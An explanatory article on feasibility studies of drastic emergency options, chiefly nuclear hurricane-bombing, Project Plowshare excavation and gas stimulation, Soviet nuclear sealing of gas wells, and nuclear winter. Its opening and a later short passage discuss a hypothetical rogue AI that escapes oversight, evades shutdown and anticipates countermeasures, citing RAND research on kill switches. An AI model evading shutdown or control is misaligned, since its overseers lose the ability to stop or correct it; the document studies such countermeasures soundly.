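# Feasibility studies of drastic emergency options, from nuclear excavation to shutting down AI

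## What emergency options are and how a feasibility study tests them

An emergency option is a drastic action that people propose for use when ordinary measures have failed or are too slow. Examples include missile shields, artificial cooling of the planet and the shutdown of large parts of the internet. A feasibility study analyzes whether anyone could carry out such an option, whether it would achieve its aim, and whether it is worth its harms and costs. These studies tend to come much later than the proposals. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), Michael Vermeer, a senior scientist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, discussed how experts respond to scenarios in which an AI system acts outside human oversight and its operators cannot readily stop it. He said "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work or how much new trouble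 they would create. His own reaction was to ask, "Could we actually do that?"

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three drastic options (nuclear explosions in space to destroy electronics, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue one) and found serious limitations in each. AI companies are building ways to shut down their own systems in an emergency, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), but researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

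### Five questions

Most of what a feasibility study has to establish about a drastic option fits under five questions.

1. Can anyone carry it out? The equipment, the trained people, the money and the time all have to exist, and an option that needs ten years of development is no use against a danger due next spring.
2. Would it achieve its aim? An option can work perfectly as a piece of engineering and still leave the danger where it was.
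3. What else would it do? Collateral harm, the damage an option does to people and systems outside its target, belongs here. So do other people's reactions, such as those of a government that mistakes the action for an attack.
4. Who could lawfully order it, and how fast? Legal authority and practical ability can come apart, in either direction.
5. Is it better than the alternatives? Doing nothing counts as an alternative, and so does dull work on prevention. Vermeer puts the point as "Why use this strategy or set of strategies and not another?"

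Engineers routinely write feasibility studies under Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up contaminated land. *Detailed Analysis*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, lists nine criteria for these studies, including implementability, cost, compliance with other laws, and short-term and long-term effectiveness. The engineers score each possible clean-up against every criterion and then compare the clean-ups with one another, a step that debates about drastic options often skip. Two other criteria, acceptance by the state and by the local community, are hard to apply to an emergency option because there may be no time to ask anyone once the emergency has begun.

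### A worked example: bombing a hurricane

People have repeatedly proposed destroying hurricanes with nuclear bombs since the 1950s, and the idea is narrow enough to work through with numbers. *Nuking Hurricanes* (Strauss, 2016) traces the most serious version to Jack Reed, a meteorologist at Sandia Laboratory, which developed US nuclear weapons. Reed had studied America's first hydrogen bomb test, which lifted a column of air more than 20 miles. In 1959 he presented a plan at a symposium of Project Plowshare, the US programme for peaceful uses of nuclear explosives. A submarine would travel underwater into the eye of the storm and launch one or more nuclear missiles. The explosion would throw the eye's warm air into the stratosphere, colder, denser air would replace it, and the winds would drop. Reed calculated that 20 megatons could slow a storm's peak winds from 100 knots to 50.

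Bombing a hurricane was more or less possible in 1959, since the bombs existed and cost several million dollars each. But Reed lacked evidence, and gathering it would have meant setting off several bombs, which officials worried would conflict with US efforts to end nuclear tests in the atmosphere. No one took up his proposal. In 1961, the head of the US Weather Bureau still told an audience that he could imagine bombing a hurricane far out at sea someday, but said the Bureau would not acquire bombs "until we know what we're doing."

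Whether bombing a hurricane would work is a question of physics, and the usual answer compares energies. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US government's weather and ocean agency, has a standing explanation for the public, Goldenberg and Willoughby's *Why don't we try to destroy tropical cyclones by nuking them*. It puts the heat that a fully developed hurricane releases at 5 to 20 × 10¹³ watts. A megaton of explosive energy is about 4.2 × 10¹⁵ joules, so Reed's 20 megatons come to 8.4 × 10¹⁶ joules. The storm would release that much heat in 28 minutes at the low end of the range and 7 minutes at the high end. Goldenberg and Willoughby also compare the storm to a 10-megaton bomb every 20 minutes, which is about 3.5 × 10¹³ watts, somewhat below their range.

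A second NOAA page, Landsea's *How much energy does a hurricane release*, gives an even larger figure, based on the heat released when water vapour condenses into rain. An average hurricane drops 1.5 centimetres of rain a day over a circle with a radius of 665 kilometres. The heat released is 6.0 × 10¹⁴ watts, equivalent to a 20-megaton bomb about every two minutes.

So far the bomb looks hopeless. But heat may be the wrong thing to measure. Most of it goes into lifting air inside the thunderstorms, and only a small part drives the winds that knock houses down. Kerry Emanuel, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this objection after asking his students to see how websites described the power of a hurricane. Five of the nine sites they found equated one day of a hurricane with 400 bombs of 20 megatons each. Emanuel, in *The power of a hurricane*, argued that the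 meaningful quantity is the power the winds lose to friction at the surface, which in a steady storm equals the power that keeps them going. For each square metre that power is

D = ρ × C × V³

where ρ is the density of the air, C is a drag coefficient and V is the wind speed near the surface. Summed over the whole storm, it comes to about 3 × 10¹² watts for an average Atlantic hurricane and ten times that for a Pacific supertyphoon. Most of the websites were therefore 10 to 100 times too high.

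| What the estimate measures | Power (watts) | Time to match a 20-megaton bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, mature hurricane (Goldenberg and Willoughby) | 5 to 20 × 10¹³ | 28 to 7 minutes |
| Heat, average hurricane (Landsea) | 6.0 × 10¹⁴ | 2.3 minutes |
| Winds, inner core of a mature hurricane (Landsea) | 1.5 × 10¹² | 15 hours |
| Winds, average Atlantic hurricane (Emanuel) | 3 × 10¹² | 8 hours |
| Winds, Pacific supertyphoon (Emanuel) | 3 × 10¹³ | 46 minutes |

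On this measure, one bomb holds as much energy as an average hurricane puts into its winds in a third of a day. Reed's target would also have been worth achieving, because the wind's power is proportional to the cube of its speed, so halving the speed cuts the power to an eighth. The famous comparison is correct about heat, but it does not by itself settle whether a bomb could weaken a hurricane. Goldenberg and Willoughby partly concede this, saying that humanity's energy supply is closer to a storm's mechanical energy than to its heat, but that it would be hard to focus that energy on one spot in a remote ocean.

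Their better argument is about weight. Barometric pressure is the weight of the air overhead. Normally about ten metric tons of air press on each square metre of the surface, but in the strongest hurricanes only nine do, and that deficit at the centre keeps the winds blowing. A bomb's shock wave raises the pressure only briefly, and once it has passed, the air weighs what it did before. To turn a Category 5 hurricane, the strongest class, into a Category 2, someone would have to add about half a ton of air over every square metre of the eye. An eye with a radius of 20 kilometres covers about 1.26 billion square metres, so that means bringing in some 630 million tons of air and keeping it there. Reed's plan did at least try to add weight, since he wanted to replace light air with dense air. The main question is whether one explosion could move that much. Nobody has tested it, but the answer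 seems to be almost certainly not, and the warm ocean that feeds the storm would still be there afterwards.

Bombing storms while they are small does not help. About 80 weak disturbances form in the Atlantic basin each year and around five become hurricanes, but Goldenberg and Willoughby say there is no way to tell in advance which ones will. Preventing one hurricane would therefore take about 16 bombs, even if every bomb worked.

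The trade winds would also carry the radioactive fallout to land fairly quickly, causing "devastating environmental problems", according to the same NOAA page. Judith Curry, an atmospheric scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, warned in PolitiFact (2019) that tampering with a hurricane could change its track and where it comes ashore. If the storm then hit a town it would otherwise have missed, residents would blame whoever had intervened.

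An American president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, so an order to bomb a hurricane could go out at once. Tom Nichols, a nuclear policy expert at the US Naval War College, told Waldman (2020) that the only obstacle would be somebody disobeying. Waldman's article, *Can Trump nuke a hurricane*, followed reports, which President Donald Trump denied, that he had repeatedly raised the idea with officials. Experts disagree about whether the order would be lawful. Sharon Squassoni, a nuclear policy expert at George Washington University, told Waldman that a non-military explosion in the atmosphere would violate the test ban treaty of 1963. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in The Independent that test bans do not cover the use of a weapon against a perceived threat, so bombing a hurricane would be stupid but legal. The text of the *Test Ban Treaty*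 seems to support Squassoni, because it forbids "any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere as well as tests. A bill to forbid the president from using nuclear weapons to alter the weather had one sponsor in 2020, and the House had not acted on it by that October.

There are good alternatives. Curry pointed to forecasts, which already give plenty of warning, and plans to limit damage, power cuts and loss of life. These would save lives even if the forecast track is slightly wrong, and they leave no fallout.

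### Critical assumptions and moral hazard

A critical assumption is a condition that must hold for an option to work. RAND has long looked for such assumptions. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), which describes a method developed for the US Army, calls an assumption important if its negation would significantly change the plan. Dewar's later book of the same name calls such assumptions "load-bearing" and distinguishes this from being vulnerable, which means that events could plausibly overturn the assumption. The assumptions to worry about are both load-bearing and vulnerable. In his example of a dinner for two on a restaurant patio, the assumption that the other person is free that evening is load-bearing. It is vulnerable if this is a first date but fairly safe if it is a spouse's birthday. The dangerous assumptions are often unwritten, such as the assumption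 that the guest eats seafood.

Reed's plan works only if the submarine reaches the hurricane's eye, the explosion brings in enough dense air, the air stays, and the fallout misses inhabited land. Each condition may sound plausible alone, but four independent conditions with a 70 per cent chance each would all hold only 24 per cent of the time. Vermeer assesses the AI options in much the same way, listing the assumptions that must hold for each to be viable.

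Moral hazard is the worry that studying or holding a backup option weakens the effort to prevent the danger. The term comes from insurance, where people with full cover may take less care. A city that believed the air force could stop hurricanes would have less reason to raise its sea wall. The worry is reasonable, but a study can also strengthen the case for prevention by showing that the backup would fail. Vermeer concluded from his own results that weak countermeasures make prevention more important. An option that nobody has studied may be more hazardous, because people can believe whatever they like about it.

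### Proposals of different kinds

The hurricane bomb is a straightforward case, but other drastic schemes differ in kind, and the five questions do not apply equally to all of them. Nuclear excavation under Project Plowshare was mainly an engineering programme. Its backers wanted harbours and canals and faced no emergency, so cost and the alternative of ordinary digging were always going to matter a lot. Nuclear winter research studied a consequence of a war plan, the effect of smoke from burning cities on the climate. It did not cover the plan's mechanics, such as whether the missiles would launch or hit their targets.

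Recent work on AI, namely Vermeer's three options and the proposals for a kill switch, comes closest to the plain meaning of an emergency option. A kill switch is any technical or legal mechanism for quickly stopping an AI system, from revoking its access to cutting the power to a building. The Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme of the 1980s, fits less well because it was a standing system to be built over many years. Solar geoengineering, which means reflecting some sunlight away from the Earth, fits only in part, since some supporters see it as a last resort and others would start early and gradually.

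Unlike a hurricane, an adversary can adapt to a countermeasure. Soviet engineers could redesign their missiles to get past a shield, so a study of the shield had to allow for that. This problem may be worse with a rogue AI because, as Vox points out, if people can work out how bad their options are, the AI probably can too.

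## Project Plowshare: excavating with nuclear explosives

Project Plowshare was the American attempt to use nuclear explosions in civil engineering and industry. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that then ran both nuclear weapons and nuclear power, approved it in June 1957. Jack Reed presented his idea of bombing hurricanes at its 1959 symposium. The government ended the project in June 1975. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program* lists 27 nuclear tests during the project, comprising 35 explosions. None led to a commercial project in the United States.

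Scientists were considering civilian uses of nuclear explosives before Project Plowshare began. In 1950 Fred Reines, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, wrote that radioactivity would keep such uses "extremely limited in scope". *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (Nordyke, 1998) explains that the hydrogen bomb made people more hopeful. Its fusion fuel was fairly cheap and left almost no long-lived radioactive waste, so designers could hope to cut both cost and contamination tenfold for a given energy. In February 1957 scientists met in secret at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California to discuss civilian uses. Edward Teller, the Livermore physicist best known for his part in the hydrogen bomb, pressed for a large programme. By October 1958 his list included two harbours in Alaska, a canal across the Alaska Peninsula, oil from tar sands and artificial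 aquifers.

Price was the main attraction. In May 1964 the AEC published the prices it expected to charge industry, which were $350,000 for a 10-kiloton explosive and $600,000 for a 2-megaton one. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15.) A customer would get 200 times the energy for 1.7 times the price. Plowshare's largest crater measured 5.7 million cubic metres and took 104 kilotons to dig. At those prices the explosive would have cost between 6 and 11 cents per cubic metre, and the digging took moments. Drilling, safety studies, evacuations and the wait for radioactivity to decay would all have cost extra. Even the programme's planners were more confident that nuclear excavation would be safe than that it would be cheaper than ordinary digging.

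### How a buried explosion digs a crater

A nuclear explosion underground vaporises the rock around it and leaves a ball of hot gas at enormous pressure. The shock wave breaks up the ground above, and the gas then pushes the broken rock up into a dome. At the right depth the dome bursts and throws most of the rock clear. Some falls back, and a bowl with a raised lip remains. An explosive buried too shallow wastes energy on the air, while one buried too deep lifts the rock but lets it drop back into the hole.

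In March 1960, Plowshare engineers measured how burial depth affects crater depth by detonating three charges of 40,000 pounds of TNT each in desert soil. The charge buried at 5.2 metres dug a crater 7.2 metres deep, the one at 10.4 metres dug a crater 8.6 metres deep, and the one at 24.4 metres left a depression 2.1 metres deep.

To compare explosions of different sizes, engineers divide the depth of burial, d, by the cube root of the yield, W:

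scaled depth = d / W^(1/3)

with d in metres and W in kilotons. Craters came out best at a scaled depth of around 40. Explosions meant to stay sealed have to go much deeper. The first Soviet test in salt, at a scaled depth of 155, still leaked radioactive gas to the surface. So an explosion that digs a good crater has to break through the surface, and it takes some of its radioactivity with it.

The largest American demonstration was Sedan, on 6 July 1962. Engineers placed a 104-kiloton thermonuclear device 194 metres down in the Nevada desert, a scaled depth of 41. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, the ground rose into a dome 90 metres high, which burst and threw out more than 10 million tonnes of earth. The crater was 390 metres wide and nearly 100 metres deep.

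Sedan also produced more fallout than any other Plowshare test. Two dust plumes carried it downwind, and the highest concentrations, over 0.22 gigabecquerels per square metre, fell in Iowa and South Dakota, more than a thousand kilometres away. HistoryNet ranks Sedan's fallout as the highest of any American nuclear test. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Plowshare Program*, an extract from its 1963 report to Congress, nevertheless declared that work on the crater had "conclusively proved" that thermonuclear explosives could be used safely, a claim the fallout over Iowa does not appear to support.

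After nine tests between 1963 and 1970, weapon designers had a cleaner explosive that, by Nordyke's account, would put less fission debris into the air than a 20-ton fission explosion. That figure excludes tritium and the radioactivity that neutrons create in the surrounding rock.

Digging a canal with explosives means setting off a row of them at once. The AEC tried this with nuclear explosives in March 1968, in a test called Buggy. Five devices of 1.08 kilotons each, placed 45.7 metres apart, dug a trench 261 metres long, 77 metres wide and 20 metres deep.

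### Project Chariot

The AEC planned its first harbour at the mouth of Ogotoruk Creek, near Cape Thompson on Alaska's Chukchi Sea coast. CoastView's *Chariot, Cape Thompson* (2026) puts the site about 50 kilometres from the village of Point Hope and 66 from Kivalina. In 1959 the plan called for a 100-kiloton explosion to make the harbour and four 20-kiloton explosions to open a channel to the sea. In November 1960 planners doubled the main charge, raising the total to 280 kilotons. The official purpose was to ship coal and oil, though Nordyke calls the harbour a demonstration.

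The AEC also paid for a large programme of environmental research. Scientists worked at the site from 1959 to 1962 under a committee chaired by John Wolfe. The AEC published their studies in 1966 as *Environment of Cape Thompson region, Alaska*, edited by Norman Wilimovsky and Wolfe. The book is an ecological baseline, a record of what lived in the area before any nuclear explosion.

The most awkward finding was that fallout could reach Iñupiat villagers through their food. Lichens have no roots and take their minerals from rain and dust, so they catch fallout directly and hold it for years. Caribou live largely on lichen through the winter, and the villagers ate caribou. Strontium-90 and caesium-137, which both have half-lives of about 30 years, could therefore pass from lichen to caribou to people, collecting in bone and muscle. An estimate of fallout per square metre of ground would not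 have accounted for this. William Pruitt, a University of Alaska biologist hired for the project, studied the food chain. Arctic caribou eaters already carried more radioactivity from distant weapons tests than people farther south did.

Other parts of the research were rougher. Arthur Piper's *Potential Effects of Project Chariot on Local Water Supplies*, a US Geological Survey study, made an order-of-magnitude estimate of how much radioactive material might get into the drinking water. Piper called it a wholly hypothetical case, based on a single set of assumptions that might not hold for the final design.

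The AEC gave up the harbour in 1962. The test ban treaty came a year later, so treaty limits cannot explain the decision. An earlier moratorium did matter indirectly, because the United States tested no nuclear devices from October 1958 to September 1961, which gave the biologists several field seasons before any shot could be fired. The World Nuclear Association attributes the decision to the Iñupiat and to conservationists who feared for the ecosystem that fed the villages, and adds that the economics were doubtful. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Decades After Project Chariot, Researchers Revisit Cape Thompson's Lagoons*, residents persuaded the AEC to drop the plan. The Department of Energy's history also mentions technical problems.

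It seems that local opposition ended Chariot and that the studies strengthened that opposition. The studies alone might not have been enough, because the full volume appeared four years after the decision. The project still affected the area. The Fish and Wildlife Service blames soil contamination for part of the region's raised cancer rate and refers to continued "nuclear testing" there, but the Department of Energy records only tracer tests, with no nuclear explosions.

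Some other excavation schemes ended for financial reasons. Australia and the United States agreed in early 1969 to study excavating a harbour with nuclear explosives at Cape Keraudren, on Australia's north-west coast, but stopped that March because the economic case was too weak. In California, highway and railway engineers wanted to cut through the Bristol Mountains with about 22 nuclear explosions totalling 1,730 kilotons, but the plan dropped out of the federal budget in 1965.

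### The canal commission

The most ambitious proposal was a new canal between the Atlantic and the Pacific. The locks on the Panama Canal limit the size of the ships that can use it. A canal at sea level would need no locks, but the builders would have to dig much deeper through the hills of the isthmus, and nuclear explosives seemed to make that affordable. In September 1964 Congress authorised the Atlantic-Pacific Interoceanic Canal Study Commission to study routes and methods, and the commission reported in December 1970.

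The savings from nuclear excavation depended on the blasts leaving nothing to dig afterwards, according to Ernest Graves, an Army engineer who worked with the Livermore scientists. If the blasts only loosened the rock, earth-moving machines would still have to move it, and most of the advantage would be lost. "Nuclear excavation wasn't going to work unless it would make a clean hole," he said in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, and the hole also had to be deep enough for the canal. By his account, the scientists knew nothing about this, and the engineers raised it as soon as they arrived.

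By July 1969, according to Keiner's *Avoiding an Elastic Collision with Knowledge*, a chapter in a history of the canal plan, surveyors had found unstable clay shale. Steep walls in weak rock slide, so a crater of the right depth might later fill in. Soviet engineers had a similar problem with their plan to dig 65 kilometres of a canal from the Pechora River towards the Volga with several hundred nuclear devices. A 1971 test in waterlogged sediment at the southern end of the route showed that nuclear excavation would not suit that stretch, and by the mid-1980s they had dropped the canal.

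Politics interfered with the American study too. Keiner lists delayed test shots, Panamanian and Colombian opposition to the field surveys, and the diversion of surveying equipment to Vietnam. The AEC had planned two more cratering tests, Sturtevant and Yawl, to cover the yields and rock types the canal required, but never fired them. The largest row of nuclear charges available as evidence was therefore Buggy, whose trench was only 20 metres deep.

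The 1963 test ban treaty was another obstacle. It forbids an underground explosion if its radioactive debris spreads beyond the borders of the country where it takes place, a condition that is hard to meet when blasting a crater on a narrow isthmus. In January 1965 the Soviet Union used a 140-kiloton nuclear explosion to create a reservoir in a Kazakh riverbed. About a fifth of the radioactive products escaped, and the United States complained after some were detected over Japan.

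The commissioners instead based their verdict on the technical feasibility of nuclear excavation, which they reported was still unproven, according to the Environment & Society Portal. They thought the political obstacles could probably be overcome if the technology worked. They advised the president not to base canal policy on it, but they wanted research to continue and were confident that someone would "someday" move earth this way. They recommended a conventionally dug canal, which Time described as 36 miles long and ten miles west of the old one. Neither canal was built.

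This study did more than any other Plowshare study to decide a proposal's fate. Its conclusion, "unproven", was fair. It rested partly on a finding about the site, the clay shale, and partly on a gap in the test record that existed largely because nobody had fired the shots. Keiner's *Assessing Mankind's Most Gigantic Biological Experiment* describes the cratering programme's political prospects as increasingly uncertain from 1968, and the AEC phased out nuclear excavation in the early 1970s.

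### Gas stimulation

Some natural gas sits in rock so tight that it barely flows to a well. A nuclear explosion deep in the rock makes a cavity, and the roof falls in, leaving a tall chimney of rubble that gas can move through easily. The explosion stays sealed underground, so it produces no crater or fallout cloud. This was the Plowshare application that companies were willing to help test.

The first test was Gasbuggy, in New Mexico in December 1967. The AEC and the El Paso Natural Gas Company detonated a 29-kiloton explosive at a depth of 1,292 metres, which produced a chimney about 100 metres high and 49 metres across. Rulison, a 40-kiloton test, followed in Colorado in September 1969. For Rio Blanco, also in Colorado, engineers fired three 33-kiloton explosives in May 1973, spaced about 130 metres apart in the same hole.

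The explosions went off without incident. Nordyke reports that they yielded significantly more gas than nearby conventional wells, but less than the planners had expected. Soviet engineers got two to three times the improvement from similar work, possibly because they were fracturing limestone and dolomite, while the Americans were fracturing mostly shale.

The gas also contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Tritium replaces ordinary hydrogen in the methane, so no filter can remove it. Designers therefore built a slimmer explosive for Rio Blanco, under 200 millimetres wide, that produced less than a fifth of a gram of tritium. Planners calculated that commercial use would give the public a radiation dose less than one per cent of natural background. Nordyke, a former director at Livermore, thinks this hardly helped, because by the early 1970s Americans would not accept a product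 with any added radioactivity.

By 1974 the partners had spent about $82 million, and officials estimated that 25 years of production would recover 15 to 40 per cent of it (roughly $12 million to $33 million). But the $82 million included the cost of developing the method, which three wells were never likely to repay. The World Nuclear Association argues that the flow would have been commercially viable if the gas had been clean enough to sell. To cover its costs, the industry would have had to treat hundreds of wells over several decades, and few companies wanted to do that as public concern about pollution grew. Hydraulic fracturing, which uses high-pressure fluid to crack the rock, was also emerging as a non-nuclear alternative.

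Opponents of Rulison lost in court in March 1970, when a federal judge in Colorado ruled that burning off the test gas posed no threat to public health. The opposition had more effect on politicians, and officials came to think Congress was unlikely to approve a commercial venture. The programme wound down after Rio Blanco because of its cost and public resistance, although the tests had shown that the method worked.

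### Putting out gas wells

A burning gas well was more urgent than a harbour or gas field project. On 1 December 1963 drillers lost control of a well in the Urtabulak gas field in Uzbekistan. It burned for almost three years and lost more than 12 million cubic metres of gas a day, over 12 billion in all. Workers could not simply cap it because the bottom 1,000 metres of its steel lining had no cement around it. When they tried, gas containing poisonous hydrogen sulphide forced its way into neighbouring wells.

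In autumn 1966 the Soviet authorities turned to a nuclear explosive to squeeze the well shut far below ground. Engineers believed an explosion would close any hole within 25 to 50 metres, depending on the yield. They drilled a slanting hole towards the runaway well, aiming for a thick layer of clay at about 1,500 metres, and used acoustic and electromagnetic instruments to estimate the gap between the two holes at 35 metres, give or take 10. They then cooled the slanting hole so that the 30-kiloton device would survive, and lowered it in. The flame went out 23 seconds after the explosion.

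They used the method on four more wells.

| Well (code name) | Date | Yield (kilotons) | Depth (metres) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urtabulak, Uzbekistan | September 1966 | 30 | about 1,500 | Sealed |
| Pamuk, Uzbekistan | May 1968 | 47 | 2,440 | Sealed after seven days |
| Mayskii, Turkmenistan (Crater) | April 1972 | 14 | 1,720 | Sealed |
| Krestishche, Ukraine (Fakel) | July 1972 | 3.8 | 2,483 | Disputed |
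| Kumzhinskiy, northern Russia (Pyrite) | May 1981 | 37.6 | 1,511 | Not sealed |

Nordyke counts four successes in five, and later writers have repeated that figure. The Ukrainian case should probably not be counted as a success. Dovbysh (2017), of Ukraine's national monitoring centre, reports in *The Nuclear Tests in Ukraine (the Ukrainian SSR)* that the explosion "did not reach its goal". Albert Vasilyev, an engineer who worked on the programme, told Reuters, in a story Fox News ran as *Russian scientists urge BP to nuke Gulf oil leak*, that there had been two misfires, one of them near Kharkiv. The closest houses there were only 400 metres away, so his team used a weak device to spare them, and the gas came back. (He dated it to 1979, but the details fit the 1972 explosion.) Nordyke had only a claim of success to go on, and he inferred from the small yield that the engineers knew exactly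 where the well was. Vasilyev's explanation is better informed, so three out of five seems the safer figure.

The method depends on knowing the position of the runaway well to within a few tens of metres, more than a kilometre down. Poor data on that position may be why the 1981 attempt failed. Engineers then had to drill relief wells, which meet the runaway well underground so that crews can pump in heavy mud and cement.

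Russia's atomic energy ministry says that all five explosions stayed sealed and that surveys found no extra radioactivity at the surface. Alexander Koldobsky, a physicist who worked on the 1972 explosion in Turkmenistan, remembered an unbearable stench and a wind blowing towards a nearby town.

### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, and a BP well about 1,500 metres under water began leaking oil into the sea. As repeated attempts to stop the leak failed, people recalled the Soviet wells. Viktor Mikhailov, a former Russian minister of nuclear energy, said that a 10-kiloton explosion would solve the problem for no more than $10 million. The Reuters story compared this with the $2.35 billion that BP had already paid in clean-up and compensation. The comparison is weak, since a bomb would not have recovered money already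 spent. Matthew Simmons, an energy banker who had advised President George W. Bush, also wanted to use a nuclear device, and Nordyke called it a logical last resort. Others, including former President Bill Clinton, had conventional explosives in mind.

The US government had known of the option since at least February 1970, when Soviet scientists in Moscow showed the AEC film of their well-fire explosions, according to Reuters' *Soviet Union* (1970). But it never seriously considered using a nuclear explosion to stop the Gulf oil spill. An Energy Department spokeswoman quoted in Dunya News' *US rejects nuclear option to stem Gulf oil spill* denied that Energy Secretary Steven Chu or anyone else was considering it. Nautilus' *How Nuclear Explosions Were Used to Save the Environment* (2014) reports that Chu's task force dismissed the idea out of hand. The economist Robin Hanson complained in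 Overcoming Bias' *Nuke That Oil Well* that BP called the idea far too risky without explaining what the risk was.

Scientists and engineers outside the task force did give reasons against using a nuclear explosive. The explosion might wreck the well without sealing it, making it impossible to close. Andy Radford, a petroleum engineer at the American Petroleum Institute, warned that it could fracture the seabed and cause an underground blowout. Washington's Blog's *Should We Nuke the Oil Well?* (2010) relays a New York Times report in which a senior Los Alamos scientist said that it would mean "exploring new ground in the midst of a disaster". He was right that it would be new, because every well in the Soviet record was on land.

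Physics Today's *White House declines to nuke gushing oil well* (2010) noted that a detonation would also break international arms treaties and might not seal the well. The 1963 treaty allows an underground explosion only if the debris stays within national territory, and the well lay about 40 miles offshore, outside US territorial waters. The United States had also signed, but not ratified, the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear explosions.

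Comparing a nuclear device with relief wells would probably have been enough alone to rule it out. Sealing a well with a bomb requires first drilling a hole to within a few tens of metres of it at great depth. BP was already drilling relief wells, which the U.S. Department of Energy's *Deepwater Horizon Source Control* (2010), the government's plan of 30 June, named as the long-term solution. A nuclear device would have replaced only the last stretch of that drilling, and would have put the well itself at risk. The Soviet programme had also been slow. Its fastest response with a known start date, the failed attempt of 1981, came more than five months after the blowout. In the Gulf, robotic submarines fitted a new cap to the well in July, and BP shut off the flow on the 15th, 86 days after the rig exploded. In September, engineers used a relief well to fill the bottom of the well with cement.

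## Nuclear winter and the idea of a survivable nuclear war

Plowshare's planners had to address the fallout from a few explosions at a time. War plans of the same period called for thousands, but until 1982 hardly anyone had asked how the resulting fires would affect the weather. Those effects mattered for two drastic options. One was a large disarming first strike, in which one side destroys most of the other's missiles, bombers and command posts before they can leave the ground. The other was to survive a nuclear war through civil defence, by evacuating cities, sheltering people from fallout and rebuilding afterwards. T. K. Jones, a senior Pentagon official, told the journalist Robert Scheer in an interview published in 1982 that people could dig a hole, cover it with doors and pile earth on top, and that "if there are enough shovels to go around, everybody's going to make it."

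Both options depend on the assumption that the worst of the damage stays near the targets and ends within weeks. That assumption would be false in a nuclear winter, a period of cold and darkness that smoke from burning cities could bring even to countries far from the war.

### How smoke could ruin a harvest

A nuclear fireball gives off a pulse of heat that ignites paper, cloth and wood kilometres away. The blast then starts more fires by breaking gas pipes, fuel tanks and electrical wiring. *Physical and Atmospheric Effects*, the first volume of an international assessment for the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), estimates that the area of devastation could reach 500 square kilometres per megaton, about the size of a major city. Where many fires merge into a firestorm, the rising column of hot air pulls in wind from all sides and carries smoke upward.

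The kind of smoke matters as much as the quantity. Elemental carbon, or soot, is black and absorbs sunlight very well. It makes up about a tenth of the smoke from a forest fire, a quarter to a third of the smoke from burning wood and paper in cities, and half or more of the smoke from burning oil and plastics. Fewer than a hundred of the largest urban areas hold 25 to 30 per cent of the developed world's combustible material. The number of explosions over cities therefore matters more for the climate than the total megatonnage.

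How long soot stays in the air depends on how high it rises. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, has almost no rain, so soot can stay there for years. Large fires can push some smoke that high directly. Dark smoke can also rise higher because sunlight warms it and the air around it.

The light that gets through a layer of soot falls exponentially with the amount overhead:

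I / I₀ = e^(−k × m)

where m is the mass of soot above each square metre of ground and k is the area of light that one gram absorbs, roughly 8 square metres. SCOPE's scientists considered 30 million tonnes of elemental carbon spread over the northern mid-latitudes. Between 30 and 70 degrees north that is about 0.27 grams per square metre, so around 12 per cent of the light would get through with the sun overhead, and less with the sun lower in the sky. This fits their own estimate of a cut of at least 90 per cent. Half as much soot would let through about a third of the light, and twice as much would let through about 1 per cent. Much of the later argument is about where on this curve a real war would fall.

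Land cools within days once smoke blocks the sunlight, but the oceans hold their heat and keep the coasts somewhat warmer. Warm smoke above cold surface air stops the air from mixing and suppresses rain, including the monsoons that water much of Asia and Africa. Crops are sensitive to quite small changes in temperature. After the Tambora volcano erupted in 1815, the world cooled by about 1°C, and Europe and America had hard freezes the next year, which became known as the "year without a summer".

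### The studies of 1982 to 1986

Official studies had overlooked the smoke from fires. When the US National Research Council published a review in 1975, nobody had yet recognised how much fires mattered, and the concern was damage to the ozone layer. The journalist Jonathan Schell argued in 1981 that ozone loss from a nuclear war could end human life, but according to *Nuclear winter: science and politics* (1988), there was little basis left by 1981 for expecting massive loss.

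The discovery began when *Ambio*, a journal of the Swedish Academy of Sciences, asked the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen for an article on ozone. He and John Birks extended it to cover pollution from fires. Using records of forest fires, they guessed in 1982 that a million square kilometres of forest might burn and produce enormous quantities of smoke. Later studies estimated that much less forest would burn, but Crutzen and Birks had identified the right problem, as the Pentagon acknowledged in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (1985), a report to Congress from the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger.

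Five American scientists then tried to calculate the cooling. They included Carl Sagan, a Cornell University astronomer already famous from television, and their study is usually called TTAPS, after their initials. Several of them had studied dust storms on Mars and then volcanic eruptions. Sagan (1983), in the magazine article *Nuclear Winter*, recalled that their model had matched the small drops in temperature measured after eruptions. They then replaced the volcano in the model with dust from ground-level explosions and smoke from fires, and simulated several dozen nuclear wars. Sagan (1983) described a handful of these in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*.

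| TTAPS case | Yield (megatons) | Explosions | Share of yield on cities and industry | What burns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline war | 5,000 | 10,400 | 20% | Inner cities and suburbs |
| Attack on military targets only | 3,000 | 2,250 | 0% | Nothing (dust only) |
| Attack on 100 city centres | 100 | 1,000 | 100% | Inner cities |
| Severe war | 10,000 | 16,160 | 15% | Inner cities |

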